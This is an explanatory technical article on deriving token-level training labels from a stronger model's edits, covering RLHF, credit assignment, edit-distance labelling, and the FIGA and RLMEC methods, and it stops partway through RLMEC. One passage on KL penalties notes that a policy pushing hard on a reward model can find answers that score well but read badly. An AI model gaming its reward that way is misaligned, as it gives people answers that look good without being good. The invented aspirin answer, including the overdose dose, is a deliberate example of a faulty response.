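# Token-level quality labels from a stronger model's edits and critiques

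## From one score per answer to a label for each token

Token-level quality labels mark which parts of an answer are good and which are bad, for use in training a language model. A token is the unit of text such a model reads and writes, a word or part of a word, and its label is usually positive, negative or neutral. Most training on feedback uses only one score for a whole answer. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to get token-level labels cheaply from a second, stronger language model. The stronger model rewrites or criticises the answer, and a program turns the changes or remarks into a label for each token. Researchers then use the labels to train a model that scores answers, or to set directly how much each token counts in training.

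The model being trained is the *policy*, and the stronger model is the *teacher*. Knowing how a policy learns without the teacher's edits makes it easier to see what the edits are supposed to add.

### How feedback trains a policy

A language model pretrained only on web text continues whatever text it receives, and does not reliably answer questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned such models into chat assistants. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps: train the language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

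The classic example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking can be split into preference pairs, each made up of the answer a person preferred (the chosen answer) and the one they ranked lower (the rejected answer). Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs.

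The reward model learns from these pairs. It is a language model whose output layer returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects such numbers with people's choices. As Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, write it out for language models, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

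P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, hardest where the reward model had the order wrong. Only differences matter here. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale until answers written by their own labellers averaged zero. The pairs are also noisy: their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

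The last step is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the tokens of that answer more or less probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each update. PPO divides a token's probability after the update by its probability before, and stops rewarding changes once this ratio moves too far from 1.

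A second limit applies to training as a whole. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score hard enough can find answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The charge comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and for a single token it is

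−β (log π(token) − log π_ref(token)),

where π is the token's probability under the policy and π_ref its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. If the copy gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the policy now gives it 0.6, the difference of the logarithms is 0.69, and at β = 0.05 the token costs 0.035. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of preference-training methods, used 0.05 with smaller reward models and 0.0325 with its largest, of 70 billion parameters.

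One score per answer is enough to train a useful assistant. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained with such scores, to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. The case for finer labels therefore depends on what useful information a single score discards.

### One reward, on the last token

PPO treats each token as a separate action and needs a reward for each, but the reward model gives only one score for the whole answer. Lambert explains that the model usually computes this score from its internal state at the final token, and that it is trained only to score whole answers. By convention, the final token receives the entire score minus its drift penalty, and the other tokens receive only their drift penalties. Xu and colleagues write the rewards for an answer of n tokens as (−KL₁, −KL₂, …, R − KLₙ), where R is the reward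 model's score and KLᵢ is the drift penalty for token i.

In an invented example, a policy answers a question about headaches with "Take two aspirin every hour with food", and the reward model scores the answer at −1.2. If we treat each word as one token and ignore the drift penalty, the seven rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1.2. The −1.2 falls on "food", one of the most harmless words in the answer.

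PPO does not simply punish "food". It spreads the reward backwards with the help of a value model, a further network that predicts the final score from the text so far. What moves a token's probability is its *advantage*, roughly how much better things turned out than the value model expected. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, give the usual formula:

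A(t) = sum over k from t to T of (γλ)^(k−t) × (r(k) + γV(k+1) − V(k)).

Here r(k) is the reward on token k, V(k) is the value model's prediction just before token k, T is the last position, and γ and λ are constants between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. With γ and λ both at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out and A(t) = R − V(t), so each token's advantage is the final score minus the value model's prediction just before that token. With γ at 1 and λ at 0, the advantage of every token except the last is V(t+1) − V(t), the change in the predicted score when that token is added. PPO can therefore penalize "hour" specifically, provided the value model's prediction falls when "hour" appears. But the value model learned its predictions from the same whole-answer scores, and their accuracy for single tokens is still disputed, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey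 of 69 papers on the problem.

That problem is *credit assignment*, finding out which actions earned a reward that arrives only at the end. Zhang defines a token's credit as the difference between the expected score with the token the policy wrote and the expected score with a substitute in its place. The text before the token and the rule for continuing after it are the same in both cases. To measure the credit of "hour" this way, one could have the policy finish a few hundred answers that begin "Take two aspirin every hour" and a few hundred that begin "Take two aspirin every day", then compare the average scores. Doing this for every token of every answer would take far more compute than the training.

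Ordinary training gets around the difficulty by using many answers. Over thousands of them, "every hour" appears in low-scoring advice more often than "every four hours" does, and incidental differences in wording average out. The number of answers needed depends on their length. Zhang puts a typical RLHF answer at about 500 tokens and solutions to hard competition mathematics at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Some widely used algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), assign the same advantage to every token of an answer. Zhang considers this a crude approximation that still works when answers are short.

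Lambert describes outcome reward models, which predict after each token whether the solution will end in a correct answer. In their training data, every token is labeled with the final verdict, so the sound steps of a failed proof are labeled "wrong" along with the faulty one. Outputting a number at every token is therefore not enough by itself. Process reward models do better because each reasoning step has its own label, but somebody has to judge each step. Fine-grained labels are scarce, and edits are one way to get them.

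### From an edit to labels

Suppose the teacher corrects the aspirin answer to "Take one aspirin every four hours". The policy's version is the *original response* and the teacher's is the *revised response*. Programs usually identify which tokens the teacher changed by using the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. It is also called the Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, who defined it in 1965.

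The computation builds up from the beginnings of the two texts. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of the original and the first j tokens of the revision. Reducing i tokens to nothing takes i deletions, and building j tokens from nothing takes j insertions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of these numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes token i of the original;
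- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts token j of the revision;
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two tokens are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other.

For the aspirin example the table looks like this, with the original running down and the revision running across.

| | (nothing) | Take | one | aspirin | every | four | hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
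| Take | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| aspirin | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| every | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| hour | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| with | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| food | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The cell where "hour" meets "four" has a 1 diagonally above it, a 2 directly above it and a 2 to its left. Because the words differ, the diagonal step adds 1 and gives 2. The other two steps give 3, so the cell gets the smaller value, 2.

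The bottom right corner holds the distance, 4. To recover the edits, the program starts at that corner and repeatedly steps back to the neighbour that produced the current number. A step up is a deletion, a step left is an insertion, and a diagonal step is a match or a substitution. "Take", "aspirin" and "every" match. "One" replaces "two", which adds 1 to the distance. "Hour with food" becomes "four hours" through two substitutions and a deletion, which add 3.

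*Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and *TLCR* (2024) then use the same rule to label the tokens. A token in the policy's original answer is negative if the edit deleted or replaced it. A token in the teacher's revision is positive if the edit inserted it or used it as a replacement. All other tokens are neutral. So "two", "hour", "with" and "food" become negative, "one", "four" and "hours" become positive, and "Take", "aspirin" and "every" stay neutral.

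The walk back can take more than one route. Here, three routes give the minimum distance of 4, and they differ in whether "hour", "with" or "food" is deleted rather than replaced. All three happen to give the same labels, because deletion and substitution both make a token negative. The labels could differ if the model's vocabulary split "hours" into "hour" and "s". The distance would still be 4, but one shortest route would keep "hour" as a match and leave it neutral, while another would replace it and make it negative. The label of "hour" would then depend on how the code breaks ties.

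Filling in the table takes little computation, since two answers of 500 tokens need only about 250,000 cells. Nearly all of the computation goes into having the teacher write the revision. The teacher is needed because two people, or two runs of a model, rarely write the same sentence. Directly comparing the worse and better answers in a preference pair would therefore mark most tokens as changed and give little information about any of them. These methods instead ask the teacher for a *minimal edit*, a rewrite that improves the answer while changing as few tokens as possible. *TLCR* likewise explains that it requests minimal changes because they make it easier to see which tokens account for the preference.

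### Dropped, missing and moved text

The word "hour" makes the original answer dangerous, since two aspirin an hour is an overdose. The phrase "with food" was fine, but the teacher dropped it, perhaps for brevity or by accident, and the rule gives it the same negative label as "hour". Changing tokens that were not at fault is called *over-editing*, and the labels do not distinguish it from necessary corrections. A policy that learns from enough such edits will learn to leave out harmless or useful advice. Asking the teacher for a minimal edit reduces this risk only as far as the teacher complies.

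Omissions cause the opposite problem, because a missing word cannot carry a label. If the policy had written "Take one aspirin every four hours" and the teacher had added "and stop if bleeding starts", the distance would be 5. The five new tokens would be positive, and the original tokens would all match and stay neutral. The policy's text would contain no negative token, even though the missing warning may be the answer's worst fault. A training method can learn from this edit only if it uses the teacher's text as well as the policy's.

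Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text. If the teacher moves "with food" from the end to the front, giving "With food take one aspirin every four hours", the distance rises from 4 to 6 (ignoring capital letters), because the shortest edit sequence deletes or replaces the phrase at the end and inserts it at the beginning. The same two words are therefore labeled negative at the end and positive at the beginning. These labels are defensible if the original position was a fault, as it might be for a caution that a reader should see before the dose. If the teacher was only tidying, both labels are noise, and moving a whole paragraph produces a hundred or more of them.

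These cases all arise because an edit does not measure credit as Zhang defines it. A negative label records that the teacher wrote something else at that point. It does not record how much the score would have changed if the policy had written something else, which is the quantity needed for training. Zhang treats the verdicts of judge models and other learned critics as proxies until someone checks them against real continuations, and edit labels should be treated the same way. They may be good proxies, since a competent teacher that changes "every hour" to "every four hours" has very likely found the fault. But this depends on the teacher's competence, which edit distance does not measure.

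### Where the idea came from

These methods combine two earlier lines of work. The use of edit distance comes from *Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu and colleagues, 2022), which both Guo and colleagues and *TLCR* credit. Liu and colleagues trained a language model on the chains of edits that turn a text at odds with human values into one in line with them, then refined the model with reinforcement learning. They report better results than earlier methods on three value-alignment benchmarks, and point out that a person can read and correct the edits. The later methods also compare texts, but they use the comparison to grade tokens rather than to teach a model to write edits.

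The other line of work collects finer human feedback. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark the faulty spans in answers to factual questions and label each one as irrelevant or repetitive text, wrong or unverifiable facts, or missing information. They then trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault and rewarded the policy during the answer as well as at its end.

Their annotation had some limits that the edit methods would inherit. Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where a faulty span began and ended, though they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so Wu and colleagues gave rewards by clause and by sentence, never by token. Edit distance always produces sharp boundaries, but only because the procedure is mechanical. Annotators also had no span to mark when information was missing, so they could record the omission only for the answer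 as a whole. The absent warning about bleeding presents the same difficulty.

Wu and colleagues' cleanest evidence for finer rewards comes from a smaller experiment on toxic language. They trained GPT-2 large, an early language model, to continue provocative prompts without becoming abusive, and used an automatic toxicity scorer, Perspective, to set rewards in two ways. One policy received a single reward for its whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused, or a negative reward if toxicity rose. They then drew four continuations per prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score from each set of four. This average was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 for the policy with one reward per text, and 0.081 for the policy with one reward per sentence, which also wrote more fluent text. Both runs used the same scorer, so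 the difference comes from where the rewards were given. However, Wu and colleagues also used Perspective for the final grading, and the texts were at most 48 tokens long.

The question-answering results are harder to interpret. In 200 test cases, annotators judged the policy with fine-grained rewards better overall than an ordinary preference-trained policy in 61 (30.5%) and worse in 49 (24.5%), with ties in the rest. That difference could be due to chance. The policies also differed in both where the rewards were placed and what question annotators answered to produce the training data. The question may matter as much as the placement, because the reward model for missing information ordered pairs of answers correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall-preference model. Narrow questions appear to be easier to learn from than "which is better?", wherever the rewards are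 placed.

Workers took about six minutes to mark the faults in an answer, no longer than they took to compare whole answers, but that is still a lot of human time for one training example. Wu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether a model such as GPT-4 could supply the fine-grained feedback instead. Before the end of 2023, Guo and colleagues had used ChatGPT to correct answers in a method called FIGA, which uses the edits as weights in fine-tuning. In 2024, RLMEC used a rewriting model to score tokens, and *TLCR* used a token classifier to assign graded rewards.

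## FIGA: edits as weights in fine-tuning

FIGA uses its token labels as weights in fine-tuning, not to train a reward model. Training makes the tokens the teacher added more probable and some of the tokens it removed less probable. Before the final tests, the procedure uses a reward model only to choose which examples to train on. Guo, Zhao and colleagues, all at Renmin University of China, presented the method at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024 and released their code and dataset.

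FIGA is designed as a middle way between supervised fine-tuning and PPO. It keeps the simple training loop of fine-tuning and adds a penalty for bad tokens. Supervised fine-tuning alone raises the probability of every token in a good answer, so the policy imitates the answer without learning which parts of it matter. PPO also learns from bad answers, but it needs three or four models in memory at once and training is often unstable.

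### Building the dataset

The policy was Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter assistant that Stanford researchers built from Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The prompts came from five public collections that included a good answer for each prompt. People wrote some of these *reference answers*, and stronger models wrote others. For instance, ShareGPT consists of conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenOrca contains answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

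Alpaca answered every prompt, and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored both its answer and the reference. Guo and colleagues kept an example only if Alpaca's answer scored below 1, the reference scored above 3, and the reference led by more than 3.5. Scores of 0.8 and 3.9, for example, fail only the third condition, because the lead is 3.1. Alpaca therefore trains on prompts that it handles badly and for which a much better answer exists.

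The teacher, gpt-3.5-turbo, first compared Alpaca's answer with the reference and named the main fault in Alpaca's: inaccuracy, missing detail, poor structure, or something else, such as harmful or off-topic content. It then revised the answer using a prompt written for that fault. For inaccuracy, it was told to bring in the accurate content of the reference and keep the original structure. For missing detail, it was told to work in details from the reference and add nothing that appeared in neither answer. For poor structure, it was told to rephrase the answer along the lines of the reference. In all three cases, it was also told to keep the edit distance from Alpaca's version low. Guo and colleagues print no prompt for the fourth category.

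The teacher was given a better answer, so it never had to find a mistake unaided. It mostly had to transfer content from that answer to the one it was correcting. This is easier than correcting an answer from its own knowledge, but it limits FIGA to prompts that already have a good answer.

The result was 17,333 triples of prompt, original response and revised response, which Guo and colleagues named SPA, for "SubPar Alignment". On average, the teacher read 952 tokens and wrote 143 for each example. At the prices of the time, $0.001 per thousand tokens read and $0.002 per thousand written, the dataset cost about $21. This excludes the reference answers, which other people had already paid for.

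The reward model gave Alpaca's original answers a mean score of −1.07, the revisions 1.78 and the references 3.94. Turning an original into its revision took 39 edits on average, and turning it into the reference took 76. The revisions achieved 57% of the possible gain in score with 52% of the edits, so each edit raised the score only slightly more than an edit toward the reference would have. The comparison slightly favors the references, because the filter had picked them for their high scores. The revisions also changed much of each answer. They made more than one edit for every four tokens in an answer of about 143 tokens, and many of the edited tokens were probably not at fault.

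### The loss

A program labels the tokens by edit distance and turns each label into a weight. In the revised response, positive tokens get the weight α and neutral tokens γ. In the original response, negative tokens get the weight β and neutral tokens 0. Fine-tuning then minimises

L = − Σ w(revised token) × log π(revised token) + Σ w(original token) × log π(original token),

where π is the probability that the policy gives a token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the same response. Lowering the first sum makes the teacher's tokens more probable, and lowering the second makes the removed tokens less probable. Guo and colleagues set α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0. With γ at 0, the unchanged tokens add nothing to the loss and serve only as context.

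FIGA penalizes a removed token only if its negative log-probability is below 0.6, meaning the policy gave it a probability above e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The penalty is meant for mistakes that the policy makes with some confidence.

The aspirin example, in which "Take two aspirin every hour with food" became "Take one aspirin every four hours", shows how the terms add up. The probabilities below are invented.

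| Token | Response | Probability | Term with the restriction | Term without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | revised | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| four | revised | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| hours | revised | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| two | original | 0.6 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| hour | original | 0.1 | 0 | −1.15 |
| with | original | 0.3 | 0 | −0.60 |
| food | original | 0.8 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Total | | | 2.55 | 0.80 |

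"Hours" contributes little to the gradient because the policy already assigns it a high probability after "four". Most of the gradient comes from "one" and "four", the tokens whose probabilities need to change.

With these numbers, however, the restriction removes the penalty on the dangerous "hour" and keeps the one on the harmless "food", because it selects tokens by the policy's confidence, which isn't necessarily related to whether they are faulty. The policy can still learn to avoid "hour" indirectly, since training makes "four" more probable. But it learns "four" after "Take one aspirin every" and has to generalize to an answer that begins "Take two aspirin every".

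Guo and colleagues compare their weights to the advantages in PPO. FIGA takes its weights directly from the edit, so it needs no value model to estimate them. But it gives every inserted token the same weight, however important the token is. Alpaca wrote all the original responses before training began, whereas PPO keeps sampling new responses from the policy as it changes. FIGA's loss also has no term that limits drift from the starting model, so nothing in it pulls the policy back if the penalties go wrong.

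### Results on Alpaca-7B

Guo and colleagues tested the trained policy on six public benchmarks and on 3,608 held-out prompts, where a reward model scored its responses. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects. TruthfulQA consists of multiple-choice questions that invite common falsehoods, and the policy passes a question if it assigns the true answer the highest probability. CrowS-Pairs and WinoGender measure social bias. The Vicuna and WizardLM benchmarks consist of open-ended requests, and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 10. Three people also compared FIGA's answers to 30 of the Vicuna prompts with each rival's.

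| Method | Reward score | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of all seven | How often people preferred FIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B (start) | 3.96 | 39.2 | 33.7 | 31.7 | 73% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.56 | 39.3 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 57% |
| PPO, SPA prompts | 4.06 | 39.6 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 73% |
| PPO, 85,000 examples | 4.54 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 33.1 | 83% |
| Direct preference optimization | 4.23 | 40.1 | 34.8 | 32.7 | 73% |
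| FIGA | 4.62 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 34.9 | |

FIGA has the highest average score, 3.2 points above the starting model and 1.8 above PPO, which used nearly five times as many examples. But PPO learned only from reward scores, while FIGA also had the reference answers and ChatGPT's revisions, so the 1.8-point gap does not measure the value of token labels.

The average is a rough measure. It multiplies the reward score by 10 but leaves ChatGPT's ratings on their scale of 1 to 10, so the two benchmarks of open-ended writing hardly affect it. TruthfulQA accounts for about three quarters of FIGA's lead over supervised fine-tuning, whose TruthfulQA score fell well below that of untrained Alpaca. Without TruthfulQA, FIGA would still come first, with 33.7 against about 32.6 for both supervised fine-tuning and the larger PPO run.

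The human judges also saw less of a difference between FIGA and supervised fine-tuning than the averages suggest. They preferred FIGA in 17 of 30 cases (57%), which could easily be chance. Fine-tuning came closest to FIGA with the judges despite having the lowest average in the table. The larger PPO run, which has the second-highest average, did worst with them. In a smaller check, three participants looked for faults in answers to 20 prompts before and after FIGA training. The number of answers with inaccuracies fell from four to one (20% to 5%), and the number lacking detail fell from seven to two (35% to 10%).

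All these figures come from a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters and a teacher that was weak by later standards, and Guo and colleagues report no margins of error. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (2024), by researchers at the same university, used FIGA as a baseline for question answering and reports that it made the policy less accurate.

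### Revisions, data and direct word scores

Guo and colleagues also trained versions of FIGA with one part removed or replaced. When they skipped the teacher and compared Alpaca's answers directly with the references, the average score fell from 34.9 to 31.1, the same as supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that working from a revision helps, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from better labels or better training text, because the version without revisions also trained the policy to write in a style further from its own.

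Dropping the reward model's filter lowered the average to 32.1. Training on 4,000 examples gave an average of 31.8, barely above the starting score, and 8,000 gave 33.4. Most of the improvement between 4,000 examples and the full set came from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 26.3 to 42.0. Giving the unchanged tokens a weight of 0.3 instead of 0 reduced the average to 33.0, which suggests that concentrating on the edits helps.

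Guo and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could judge words directly, without edit distance. They showed it the original and a better response and asked for a list of words, each with a score from 0 to 5 for how much it improved the answer. One version rescaled the scores to weights between 0.7 and 1.3 and gave a weight of 0.3 to every word ChatGPT had not mentioned. Another gave a weight of 1 to every word with a score above zero and ignored the rest. Neither version penalised any tokens, so the fair comparison is with FIGA's edit labels at β = 0. The edit labels averaged 34.2, while the two versions of direct scoring averaged 31.4 and 31.6, slightly below Alpaca without further training.

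A cruder method, which gave a weight of 1 to each revised token that appeared nowhere in the original, averaged 32.7 and did better than ChatGPT's scores. ChatGPT's scores may have done poorly because a list of words does not identify places in a text. If "every" occurs four times, a score for "every" does not indicate which occurrence improved the answer, whereas an edit changes a particular one. Scoring each word's contribution is also a less natural task for the teacher than rewriting a sentence. But TruthfulQA again inflates the difference. Without it, the edit labels lead the direct scores by less than one point, and a newer teacher might close that gap.

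### Why unrestricted penalties do harm

The largest effects in these experiments came from the penalties.

| Removed tokens that FIGA penalises | Reward score | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 4.61 | 41.0 | 34.2 |
| Only those with a probability above about 0.55 | 4.62 | 40.8 | 34.9 |
| Only those with a probability below about 0.55 | 3.80 | 30.2 | 29.3 |
| All | 3.01 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

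Penalising every removed token left the policy far worse than it was before training. Its MMLU score of 28.1 is close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The two damaged policies scored better for bias on CrowS-Pairs, but choosing at random would earn a perfect score on that test. Well-chosen penalties raised the average by 0.7, a small gain compared with that damage. A five-point rise on TruthfulQA accounts for the whole gain, since gains and losses on the other tests cancel out.

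The trouble arises partly because the loss has no lower bound. In the aspirin example, the three positive tokens can reduce the loss by at most 2.92, when the policy is certain of all of them. Pushing "hour" from a probability of 0.1 to 0.001 reduces it by 2.30, and another hundredfold cut reduces it by 2.30 again. By then the policy almost never writes "hour", so further cuts teach it nothing useful. The restriction prevents this if the program rechecks the 0.55 limit at each update, because the penalty on a token then stops once its probability falls below the limit.

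Another part is where the removed probability goes. A language model gives each candidate next token a raw score, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. One step against a token with probability p lowers its score by (1 − p) times the step size. The step raises every other token's score by that token's own probability times the step size, so the scores of the tokens that were already likely rise the most.

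Suppose that after "Take two aspirin every" the policy considers only three continuations. The table shows how one very large step, of size 1, affects them.

| Next word | Before | After a penalty on "hour" | After a penalty on "morning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| morning | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| four | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| hour | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The penalty on "hour" lowers the probability of "hour", but it also lowers that of "four", the word the teacher wanted, and "morning" gains the probability they lose. A penalty on "morning", the most likely word, raises both alternatives. For small steps, an unpenalised token gains only if its probability is greater than S − p(1 − p), where p is the penalised token's probability and S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the other tokens. When p is above one half, this threshold cannot be positive, so every alternative gains. Guo and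 colleagues chose FIGA's limit of 0.55 to target confident mistakes, but because it is just above one half, it also keeps the penalties in the range where every alternative gains.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, by Ren and Sutherland, later called this the "squeezing effect" and used it to explain why long DPO training can make even the desired answers less probable. The derivation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) agrees with the arithmetic above that the less probable the penalised output was, the more the most likely output gains and the more the others lose. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a loss of variety in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to the same cause. None of these papers studied FIGA, so it is an inference that the same effect explains what went wrong there, but it fits the ablations, in which the penalties on improbable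 tokens caused the damage.

In a real network, the same parameters produce the probabilities at every position, so a large update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured this effect during a reinforcement learning update. Among tokens that already had a probability above 0.75 and should have become more probable, slightly fewer than half did, because updates for low-probability tokens outweighed theirs. The remedy was to give less weight to tokens with lower probabilities. *ThinkTuning* (2025) uses a cut-off more like FIGA's and drops penalties on tokens in which the model has little confidence.

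The form of the penalty also matters. FIGA's pushes a token down with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it acts hardest on the mistakes that the policy is least likely to make. The reinforcement learning objective in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) has a strength of p(1 − p), which is close to zero for rare tokens. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) penalises a token by −log(1 − p), which gives a strength of p. This penalty shrinks to zero as the token becomes rarer, so there is little to gain from pushing an improbable token down further. Training with it reduced repeated four-word sequences in a model's most probable continuations from 44% to 6%, while perplexity on real text, for which lower is better, rose only slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. Repetition is an easier target than the faults in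 SPA, since a program can detect it without a teacher. But the result suggests that FIGA's harm came from using log p as a penalty on rare tokens, rather than from penalising tokens at all.

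## RLMEC: a rewriting model that scores tokens

FIGA gives every inserted token the same weight, and its teacher has to rewrite every training example. RLMEC, short for Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint, uses a smaller model for most of this work. The teacher corrects a sample of the policy's wrong answers, and the smaller model learns to make the same kind of correction. The probabilities it assigns to the policy's tokens become their rewards. Chen, Zhou and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and the video company Kuaishou, presented the method in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* and tested it on question answering and mathematics.

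### Training the rewriter

The policy first answers the training questions, and a program keeps only the incorrect answers. Chen and colleagues sent some of these to Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, with the question and a correct worked solution.

Claude 2 did two tasks on each wrong answer. For the first, a program split the answer into steps at every full stop and question mark, and Claude 2 gave the number of the first wrong step. The prompt included a warning that an answer may use a different method from the worked solution and still be correct. For the second, Claude 2 rewrote the answer to reach the correct result with minimal changes. The prompt also had a few handwritten examples, and the ones for rewriting changed very few tokens.

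RLMEC locates the error first because a wrong step usually causes errors in the steps after it. The rewrite should leave everything before the wrong step unchanged. The formula for the second task takes the located step as an input, but the printed prompt has no place for it.

The smaller model, the *rewriter*, starts as a copy of the policy and learns both tasks by ordinary fine-tuning on Claude 2's outputs. For question answering, the starting model was LLaMA 2 after fine-tuning on two sets of questions. For mathematics, it was MAmmoTH, which other researchers had trained on worked solutions. Chen and colleagues used versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

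In RLMEC's released code, the rewriter corrects the policy's answers and then scores their tokens, all before the policy's training begins. As in FIGA, the policy therefore learns from answers that its starting version wrote, and new kinds of mistakes that appear during training get no score.

### From probabilities to rewards

To score an answer, a program gives the rewriter the rewriting prompt with the question, the correct solution and the policy's answer. It then feeds in the policy's answer a second time, in the place where the correction should go, and reads off the probability of each token in turn. The reward for token t is

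R(t) = clip(P(t) − 0.5, α, β),

where P(t) is the rewriter's probability for t after everything before it, and "clip" means that values below α become α and values above β become β. In a wrong answer, α is −0.1 and β is 0. In a right answer, α is 0 and β is 0.5.

| Rewriter's probability for the token | P − 0.5 | Reward in a wrong answer | Reward in a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.1 | 0 |
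| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

A high probability means that the rewriter would keep the token, and a low probability means that it would write a different one. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the rewriter as estimating how likely each token is to be edited.

The scores depend on training the model with minimal edits. An ordinary language model gives a low probability to any unexpected wording, even if it is correct. A model trained to copy its input except where there is a fault should give copied tokens probabilities near 1, whatever their style, so a low probability points to a fault. How well this works depends on how sparingly Claude 2 edited.

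The clipping discards much of the detail in the probabilities. In a wrong answer, every token with a probability below 0.4 gets the same −0.1 and every token above 0.5 gets 0, so the rewards are close to the plain negative and neutral labels of edit distance. In a right answer, a rewriter that has learned to copy sound text will give nearly every token a reward of almost 0.5, much like one score for the whole answer, so the information about individual tokens comes mainly from the wrong answers.

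Right and wrong answers also carry very different total rewards. Forty tokens at 0.95 in a right answer add up to 18, while two faulty tokens in a wrong answer add up to −0.2. This imbalance matters less than the totals suggest, because the policy already gives many of its own tokens a high probability, and rewarding those tokens hardly changes it. The verdict on the whole answer sets the limits on each token's reward, so a faulty step in an answer that ends correctly can never receive a penalty.

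Chen and colleagues illustrate the rewards with a number series: 1.25, 7.5, a blank, 270, 1620. Each number is six times the one before, so the blank is 45, which is option C. The policy's output contains a correct explanation of the rule but gives B as the answer. If the rewriter gives "B" a probability of 0.05 and every other token 0.95, then "B" receives −0.1 and each token in the explanation receives 0.

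PPO without a value model gave every token of this answer the same reward. PPO with a value model gave the early tokens lower rewards than the later ones, although the early tokens were correct and the last token was wrong. Chen and colleagues chose this single example, and they show all these rewards before clipping, as shades of colour.

It is also an easy case, because the correct solution has almost the same wording as the policy's answer. Without a rewriter, a direct comparison using edit distance would mark the faulty "B" as negative, though it would also mark the harmless words "step by step", which the correct solution leaves out. The rewriter is more useful when a policy solves a problem in its own words, because a direct comparison would then mark most of the text as changed.

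Another advantage of scoring by probability over edit labels is that it can penalise an omission, such as the missing warning about bleeding in the aspirin example. This follows from the formula, though Chen and colleagues don't discuss it. The rewriter should give a low probability to the token that ends the answer after "every four hours", where the warning should have started. That token then gets a penalty, provided the program scores it.

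### Tokens after the first mistake

The rewriter scores each token given the text the policy has already written, including any errors. The scores are therefore hard to interpret after the policy makes an error.

*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* includes a mathematics problem that asks how many customers a waiter has if he starts with 12, 15 leave, and 14 arrive. The expected answer is 11. The policy wrote 12 − 15 = 3, then 14 + 3 = 17, and answered 17. The first mistake is the "3", which should be −3, and a good rewriter will give it a low probability. The second step adds correctly but uses the wrong number from the first.

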